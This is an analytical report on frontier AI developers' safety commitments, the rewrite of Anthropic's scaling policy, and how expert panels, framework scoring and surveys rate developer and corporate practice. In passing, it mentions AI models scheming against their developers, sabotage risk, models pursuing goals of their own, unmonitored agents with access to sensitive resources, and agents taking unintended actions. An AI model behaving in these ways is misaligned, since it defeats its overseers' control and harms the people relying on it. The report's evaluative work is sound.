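The collective action argument is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it. It depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, how careless its competitors are and how much its safety research helps. Every other leading developer can make the same argument about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the result as a vicious cycle, in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to weaken them further.

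If the problem is one of collective action, regulation is the obvious remedy. Williams and Freund accept that the political climate makes regulation difficult, but they think Anthropic has done less to get stronger rules than its own reasoning calls for.

### The November 2026 statement

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, many close observers were less forgiving than Williams and Freund. They believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a criticism that restoring the pledge to pause would not address. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argued that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and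 too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center itself also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

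*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. This range suggests that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but people with such different views of AI probably don't agree on what a safe company would do. The statement is also not fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's criticism, because the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed it, as did David Krueger, one of the experts who graded companies for the index.

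Anthropic announced the February rewrite, gave its reasons and listed the parts of its old approach that had failed, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The rewrite did weaken the safeguards Anthropic had promised for future models, but Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any protections already in place.

An Anthropic spokesperson, replying to the wider criticism, told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence of such a race. But companies can also copy a retreat, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. The trend began before that rewrite, since OpenAI had added its condition about competitors ten months earlier, in April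 2025.

### Broken, rewritten and vague promises

A company can break a safety promise, rewrite it before having to keep it, or make it so vague that nobody could show it was broken. People often describe all three cases as broken promises.

Z.ai clearly broke a promise, because it has not published the safety framework it agreed to publish by a certain date. Anthropic has admitted to smaller failures. When it reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from its models. It judged that both posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have mattered, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

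Some promises were rewritten before they applied. Anthropic's pledge to pause is one, since there is no public evidence that the company ever had to pause and refused to. A less famous promise came closer to applying. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

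Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so readers lost little information in that case. But they lost the assurance that the company would have to publish something similar next time.

Anthropic had made a smaller change of this kind in May 2025, eight days before it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a stolen model was less likely to lead to this. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. The word "quietly" describes this change better than it describes the February rewrite.

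An audit that compares a company's conduct with its current policy would miss such changes. Finding them requires comparing the old and new versions, which is easy for Anthropic because it keeps both online with a list of changes. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar shift outside the frameworks, reporting that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

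Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been broken. Most of the White House commitment on risks to society is this vague. So is a developer's promise to make a "strong argument" for safety if the developer also decides what counts as strong. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for example six months after signing.

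More precise promises would probably make more failures visible. Anthropic had promised to test every three months, so testing three days late counted as a failure, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. A company that promises to test "regularly" never has to admit a delay, so counting admitted failures can make the more careful company look worse.

### Promises that companies carry out

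Developers keep many of their promises. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run filters on its most capable models that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build them. It had set a threshold, could not rule out that a model had reached it, and switched on the filters, which is how a framework is supposed to work. Some other companies have introduced similar filters.

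Testing for dangerous capabilities has also become routine at the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with comparatively broad risk assessments and strong outside testing, and Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do research autonomously or scheme against their developers. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. These reports cover actual misuse after release, which developers can only try to predict from earlier tests.

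Anthropic has also kept to its new schedule. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, published the first in February 2026 and had another out by August. Judging by the headings in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Anthropic made some embarrassing admissions in it, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a case of training directly on misaligned behaviour. By April, Anthropic had also met two of its published safety goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic set these goals itself and was the judge of whether it had met them.

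Most promises companies keep don't require them to give up a launch. A developer can run tests, publish reports and pay people to find flaws while it trains the next model. Filters are a partial exception because they cost money and can block legitimate users, but Anthropic describes the cost of its current safeguards as reasonable. The pledges that companies have weakened are the ones that could have stopped a release.

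Companies may still hold back without a pledge, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they did when they slowed part of their training. Anthropic's policy also lets it pause whenever it sees fit. But because Anthropic is also free not to pause, a competitor deciding whether to slow down too can't count on it to do so.

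## How expert panels grade developers

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but judging its quality takes expertise. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to do this for its AI Safety Index, which comes out about twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the panel graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3) and Mistral came last with an F (0.33). No company has scored above a C+ in the last three editions.

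### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic, such as military use of AI or rewards for reporting flaws, rather than a yes-or-no question like those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The staff summarise what every company has done on each topic. They collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from model cards, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

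Seven reviewers then read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. One might give more weight to lawsuits over users' deaths than to benchmark scores, and another might do the opposite.

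The grading sheets define each letter grade so reviewers judge companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. For governance, a B means a company has defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, and an F means it has no credible system of accountability.

The institute converts the letters to numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. If three reviewers give a company B, C+ and C− in one domain, its score for that domain is the average of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, which is 2.33, a C+. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so every domain counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten.

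The institute appears to round down when it converts scores back into letters. Its table gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, but the accompanying text calls the same score a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition with 2.31, so its grade in the table fell by a step when its score fell by only 0.03. Rounding also hides differences among the lowest scores, since an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

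### The grades in July 2026

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
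| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 (F) |

**Existential safety** has the lowest grades. It covers companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C−, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. Reviewers credited the three leading companies for their research and their support for outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit safety strategy. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, arguing that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

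The top three companies all received a C+ for **risk assessment**, though reviewers considered OpenAI's testing the broadest. The reviewers faulted every company for not running a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, when they have the model's help. The evidence sheets list preliminary results from a laboratory trial for Google, but these apparently come from its report on an earlier Gemini model. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished after its own staff were already using the model widely, so the testers could not have caught a danger to the company itself in time.

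The companies rank differently in **current harms**, the domain in which reviewers look most closely at what happened to people. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, ahead of Meta's D−. Alibaba did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks. Reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict against it, and xAI failed after people used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors.

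The institute added military use to this domain in 2026, but reviewers applied it unevenly. They explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Yet the institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as also seeking defence work. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain.

xAI has published a framework but earned a D in **safety frameworks**, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. Reviewers considered xAI's thresholds almost meaningless because nobody at the company has clear authority to act on them. They raised the two Chinese companies' grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams.

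When grading governance, reviewers looked at companies' conduct as well as their policies. Meta's written whistleblowing rules scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it, which they would have missed if they had looked only at documents.

### Lower grades for information sharing

Eight companies appeared in both of the institute's last two editions, and six of them received a lower grade for information sharing in 2026 than in Winter 2025.

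| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A− | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| xAI | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | D |
| DeepSeek | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D |
| Meta | D− | D+ |

A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company published less, because this domain covers much more than disclosure. Only two of its ten indicators concern technical documents. These are the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to its model, and the specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both. Five others record whether a company joined voluntary schemes, signed a public statement or answered the institute's survey. The remaining three cover incident reporting, what leaders say about extreme risks, and the company's position on AI laws. None of the ten covers what data or how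 much computing power the developer used.

Reviewers criticised OpenAI for changing its position on state legislation, including a reversal in Illinois within a month, so its grade reflects its political conduct as well as its documents. Answering the survey may also have affected some grades. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell by a full letter. Meta's grade rose by two steps when it answered in 2026, after not answering in 2025.

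Changes in the panel could also explain some of the movement, since two of the eight reviewers from Winter 2025 left and Trager joined. The grades of companies that publish little seem especially unstable. DeepSeek's overall score was 0.37 in the institute's Summer 2025 edition, 1.02 that winter and 0.47 in 2026, while Anthropic's stayed between 2.64 and 2.67. DeepSeek publishes so little that a reviewer's grade for it depends heavily on how they treat missing information.

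### Scoring safety frameworks line by line

A more detailed way to grade companies is to break their promises into small parts and score each one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for the 12 companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. All six researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management.

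The grading uses 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

One criterion is whether a company describes how much harm it is willing to risk. Meta scored 75% for listing the specific catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread fraud that causes serious economic damage. xAI scored 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

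Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was just behind Anthropic at 33%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues found these parts of the frameworks especially weak:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
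- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. None stated both how bad an outcome could be and how likely it could be before the company would stop.
- **Loss of control.** The median score was 6% for measures to keep a misaligned model from causing harm. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Scores are low partly because of the standard the researchers chose. Nuclear power and aviation companies have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. To allow for this, the researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For governance alone, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This is good evidence that companies could improve their governance rules without waiting for new science, since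 banks already have roles such as risk officer and internal auditor.

The highest scores are weaker evidence that the leading developers could easily keep all those promises, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for both its risk committee and its commitment to yearly outside audits. A company with less capable models can promise strict controls more easily because it is less likely to have to use them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place overall.

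This method is good at catching small changes in wording. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils, but the third replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the company lost marks. xAI lost marks when it changed "would" to "may" in several promises. A panel member reading hundreds of pages about nine companies could easily overlook such edits.

A company can score well with a bad policy. For instance, the researchers check whether the company has set a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model. They also don't check whether the company keeps its promises. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

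The scores also cover older documents, including the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained its pledge to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Where the rankings differ

The table lists these scores beside those from the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A dash means the raters did not cover the company.

| Company | Expert panel, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Framework score, 2025 | Disclosure score, 2025 (out of 100) |
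| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| IBM | – | – | 95 |

The panel and the disclosure index rank the eight companies they both cover fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would be perfect agreement). Anthropic leads those eight on both and also has the highest framework score. But all three methods rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is better evidence that Anthropic documents its safety work well than that its models are the safest.

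DeepSeek's position differs most between the two rankings: it is fourth of the eight on disclosure and seventh with the panel. It earns disclosure points for explaining how it built its models, but the panel gives little credit for that. The panel looks for dangerous-capability tests and a safety framework, and DeepSeek has published neither. A researcher who wants to study how a model works may reasonably prefer the disclosure ranking, while a government worried about biological weapons may reasonably prefer the panel's.

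xAI is last of the eight on disclosure and sixth with the panel. It publishes a safety framework and some of its system prompts, which count for more with the panel than they do in an index with 34 questions about data, labour and computing power. IBM, the leader on disclosure, has no panel grade because the institute chooses companies mainly for having the most capable models. A customer comparing IBM with Anthropic can therefore use only one of the three columns.

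Meta and Google DeepMind have almost the same framework score but very different panel scores. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit plans for modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. The panel also considers Google's tests, research and model cards. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

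The panel's grades for frameworks are not fully independent of SaferAI's work. The panel does its own grading, but the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's 2025 scoring sheet on risk governance used criteria numbered the same way as SaferAI's, and gave Anthropic 48% and OpenAI 38%. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 49% and 35%. These similar results should not count as two separate confirmations.

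### How far to trust the panel

Low grades help the institute's campaign for stricter AI regulation. When Tegmark, its chair, discussed the Winter 2025 grades with Fortune (2025), he blamed a lack of regulation for companies putting competition ahead of safety. Some reviewers hold similar views. David Krueger called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the institute's website.

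The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that the reviewers alone decide the grades. But its staff choose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Existential safety makes up one sixth of the score, a weight that an economist who thought catastrophic AI risk was remote would probably not have chosen.

Including the existential safety domain lowers the companies' scores but has little effect on their ranking. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would rise to about 2.9, a B−. The order of the nine companies would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are only 0.01 apart, might swap places. Someone who doubts the institute's views on extinction can therefore still use most of the ranking while disregarding the claim that every company is barely passing or worse.

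A more specific complaint is that the Future of Life Institute made endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement an indicator, even though it organised the statement itself. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. The indicator's description does not name the organiser. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey.

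A rater should not give companies credit for supporting its own campaign, but the effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, signing the statement could add at most about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive signed it, and Z.ai still received a D for information sharing.

A bigger problem is that the institute doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades. A domain score of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the reviewers gave an A and the other half an F. The institute reports that reviewers disagreed about the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but not how far apart their grades were. Some found too little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

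Small differences between companies or years therefore deserve little attention. If one reviewer had raised OpenAI's grade in a single domain from a C to a B, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, even if all seven reviewers had graded that domain. OpenAI needed roughly that much to keep its C+. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without names, which would show how much reviewers disagreed and still protect them from pressure by companies. Stelling and colleagues go further and publish a score for each of their 780 combinations of company and criterion, along with supporting quotations and reasons.

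The panel also favours companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does, and that it has to assume companies' official statements are true. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it may undervalue a careful safety culture because that is hard to document.

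Chinese companies are particularly hard to grade fairly because they may follow government rules instead of publishing voluntary promises. The institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain. Some of these are legally binding. For example, companies must label AI-generated content, and can face fines or lose their licences. The summary makes grading fairer, but reviewers still have to guess how well a company complies.

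Publicity can also count against a company. Reviewers know about the lawsuits involving OpenAI and Meta because both companies have huge numbers of users and journalists follow them closely. A smaller developer's chatbot might do more harm per user without anyone noticing. The institute acknowledges that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm, because they leave out effects such as damage to education and growing dependence on AI.

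The grades are already out of date for anyone choosing a model. Reviewers judged Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI on GPT-5.5, and both companies have since replaced those models. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before the date on the system card for Claude Fable 5, so nothing in that card affected Anthropic's grade.

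## Policy and practice in organisations that use AI

The disclosure indexes and expert panels cover developers, but most organisations that use AI don't build their own models. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model still has to decide which tasks to give it, who checks its output and who can switch it off. Evidence about these deployers comes mainly from asking their managers and reading what they publish. Both sources suggest that policies have spread faster than the work needed to carry them out.

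### What managers reported

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey have twice surveyed businesses about responsible AI. The first survey had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The second covered about 500 organisations and ran from December 2025 to January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025.

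| Survey result | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had no responsible AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Had no business function in charge of AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| Average maturity score | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |
| Rated their response to incidents "excellent" (of those that had one) | 28% | 18% |
| Named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle | 51% | 59% |

The share of organisations without a policy fell by more than half. This figure comes from a question about the effects of policies, where one possible answer was "have not implemented". An organisation with a page of principles therefore counts the same as one with a detailed rulebook.

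The maturity score is meant to capture practice as well as policy. McKinsey places organisations on four levels:

1. The organisation has developed basic responsible AI practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. Its practices are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational.

An insurer at level 1 might have designed a bias test for its claims software. At level 2, some teams would be using the test, and at level 3, every team that needed it would be. At level 4, the insurer would also be looking for new kinds of bias before customers complained.

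The average is 2.3, so the typical organisation is probably still at level 2. Only about 30% reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) reports that under 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into operation.

The fall in "excellent" ratings for incident response is weaker evidence than it looks, because only organisations that had had an incident answered the question. The published percentages are consistent with 64 organisations answering in the first round and 38 in the second. If so, "excellent" ratings fell from 18 (28%) to seven (18%), and three more in the second round would have raised the share to 26%. The fall in the combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings, from about 67% to 42%, is more convincing.

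Confidence may have fallen because some managers learned from experience how hard it is to respond well to incidents, rather than because responses got worse. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share of all organisations with any incident stayed at 8%, although public incident databases recorded a sharp rise in incidents.

One widely repeated figure from the survey is wrong. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites 17% growth in AI governance roles as a sign that the profession is maturing, and Stanford HAI's own summary gives the same figure. In the underlying data, the share of organisations that put a dedicated AI governance role in charge rose from 14% to 17%. This is a modest increase, and it doesn't measure the number of jobs.

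Organisations that gave responsibility to a dedicated role or to an audit or ethics team averaged 2.6 for maturity, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly accountable. The appointment may not be the cause of the higher score, because a company that takes responsible AI seriously would probably both appoint someone and do more of the work.

### Risks that organisations recognise and risks they act on

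Survey respondents also reported which AI risks their organisations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The table gives the main answers for 2025, with the differences in percentage points.

| Risk | Relevant | Mitigated | Difference | Difference in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 13 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 13 |
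| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 14 |
| Intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 | 19 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | – |
| Reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 14 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 14 |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 5 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 12 |

Nearly every organisation that worries about inaccuracy is doing something about it. Wrong answers quickly hurt the company's own business, and having a person check the output is an obvious, if expensive, remedy. For explainability and for autonomous actions, the number of organisations addressing the risk is only about two thirds of the number worried about it. These are harder technical problems, and many companies have only recently started using agents that can act on their own.

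The gap for autonomous actions is larger than the gaps for intellectual property and privacy, which McKinsey singles out as especially large. It is also the most worrying, because an agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its output.

Most of the gaps narrowed between the two rounds, but a gap can narrow without any increase in mitigation if fewer organisations consider the risk relevant. The share mitigating privacy risks fell from 46% to 44%, and the gap shrank only because the share that considered privacy relevant fell further, from 60% to 54%.

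Fairness had one of the smallest gaps in 2024, yet the share of organisations working on it fell from 29% to 22% in 2025. Seven in ten did not consider it a relevant risk. Some may use AI only for tasks such as writing code, where fairness matters less. Still, organisations generally attend most to risks that could cost them money, and less to those that fall mainly on other people, such as an applicant whom a biased tool rejects.

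### How far to trust the answers

The respondents rated their own organisations, and those in the second round were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. A company that employs such a person is more likely to have a policy, and that person has reasons to think well of it. The survey had no respondents from China, so Asia-Pacific's average maturity score of 2.5, the highest of any region, excludes the region's largest economy.

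Changes between the rounds are hard to interpret because McKinsey surveyed fewer organisations the second time and added AI agents as a fifth subject in the maturity score. The drop from 24% to 11% is too large to be chance, but a different mix of respondents could explain part of it. Regional scores also need caution because McKinsey reports a first-round score of 2.4 for the United States, while Stanford HAI reports 2.1 for North America. Both can be right only if respondents elsewhere in the region scored much lower.

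McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it benefits if readers conclude that companies are unprepared and that spending on responsible AI pays off. It reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI are far more likely to make substantial profits from AI, and concludes that this spending is "not a tax on innovation". But the organisations that can spend that much are mostly very large, and large companies may profit more from AI for other reasons.

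The evidence that policies bring benefits is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The share of all respondents who credited their policies with better business operations rose from 32% to 36%, but more organisations had a policy in the second round. Among organisations with a policy, the share was about 42% in the first round and 40% in the second. In the same group, the share crediting policies with customer trust stayed at about 34%, while the share reporting fewer incidents rose from 22% to about 28%.

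The survey still has some value. Managers have little reason to exaggerate how unprepared they are, so their admissions are more believable than their claims of progress.

### What companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative relies mainly on public documents instead of managers' opinions. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers favoured large companies and gave more weight to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers.

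A language model read each company's reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire, answering only the questions that the documents explicitly answered. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

| What the company disclosed | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
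| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to whoever is responsible | 15.4% |
| Use of a formal governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Companies disclose strategies and board oversight far more often than the tools staff would need to put them into practice. One such tool is a model register, a list of the AI systems a company uses. Without one, a board that wants every system checked for bias may not know how many systems there are.

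Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7% also disclosed an oversight policy. An impact assessment identifies who could be harmed, and an oversight policy sets out who intervenes when that happens.

Like developers, these companies may do more than they disclose, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO recorded missing answers only as "insufficient information". Part of the contrast in the table comes from what companies usually publish. Annual reports normally mention board committees, but a model register is an internal tool that few investors ask to see.

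Training is a fairer comparison, because a company with a good programme would want to mention it. 31% of companies said they trained staff in AI, but only 12% described structured training with comprehensive coverage.

Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. The sample leans towards large companies, so the average business probably discloses less than the table suggests.

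In the survey, 89% of organisations had a policy, while fewer than half of the companies in the Initiative's dataset published a strategy. Both findings can be true because a company can have a policy that it never publishes. Like the survey, the Initiative mostly measures documents. A company that discloses a human-oversight policy may still have staff who approve whatever the AI recommends.

### Why policies spread faster than practice

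Sociologists were studying the gap between policy and practice long before companies had AI policies. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, programmes and procedures because society expects a respectable organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. Following them closely can make the work less efficient, so organisations keep their formal structure separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. To maintain this separation, managers avoid inspecting too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

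Suppose investors ask a retailer how it governs AI. The retailer can write a policy and set up a committee within weeks, but testing each of its 40 AI tools would take many months of staff time and might delay a launch. If the investors can see the policy but not the testing, the retailer gets most of the benefit without testing the tools.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that growing demands for transparency make a policy that nobody follows look like a moral failure, which gives organisations more reason to carry their policies out. But the resulting activity may do little to achieve a policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell called this means-ends decoupling, and expected it to be more common where results are hard to measure.

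A bank might run a fairness test every quarter, as its policy requires, and file the results without changing any lending decisions. An auditor who compared the bank's policy with its practice would find no gap, but rejected applicants would be no better off.

Decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. They also found that where local units responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, notes that gaps can also start with lower-level employees who have unclear duties and no reward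 for ethical work.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) points out that people who share a commitment to responsible AI may still disagree about what it requires. Shaming might work on a company that is only pretending to be committed, but one that is sincere but unsure what to do needs clearer instructions and someone with the time to follow them.

### Obstacles inside organisations

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the people whose job is to turn principles into practice. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology and consulting firms. Colleagues were usually friendly towards these staff, but three things got in their way:

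- **Launches.** Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted changes that would delay a release. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded growth in revenue or users, which is easy to count. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.
- **Reorganisations.** Staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and lost them whenever the company rearranged its teams. One intern had three bosses in three months.

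One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Another interviewee had left a job partly because he expected that, if something went wrong, he would become the whistleblower and nobody would protect him.

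The study is small, and many of the people the researchers approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. It also describes technology companies as they were several years ago, but later research has found similar problems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups had the most trouble because they were trying to survive and had no dedicated teams.

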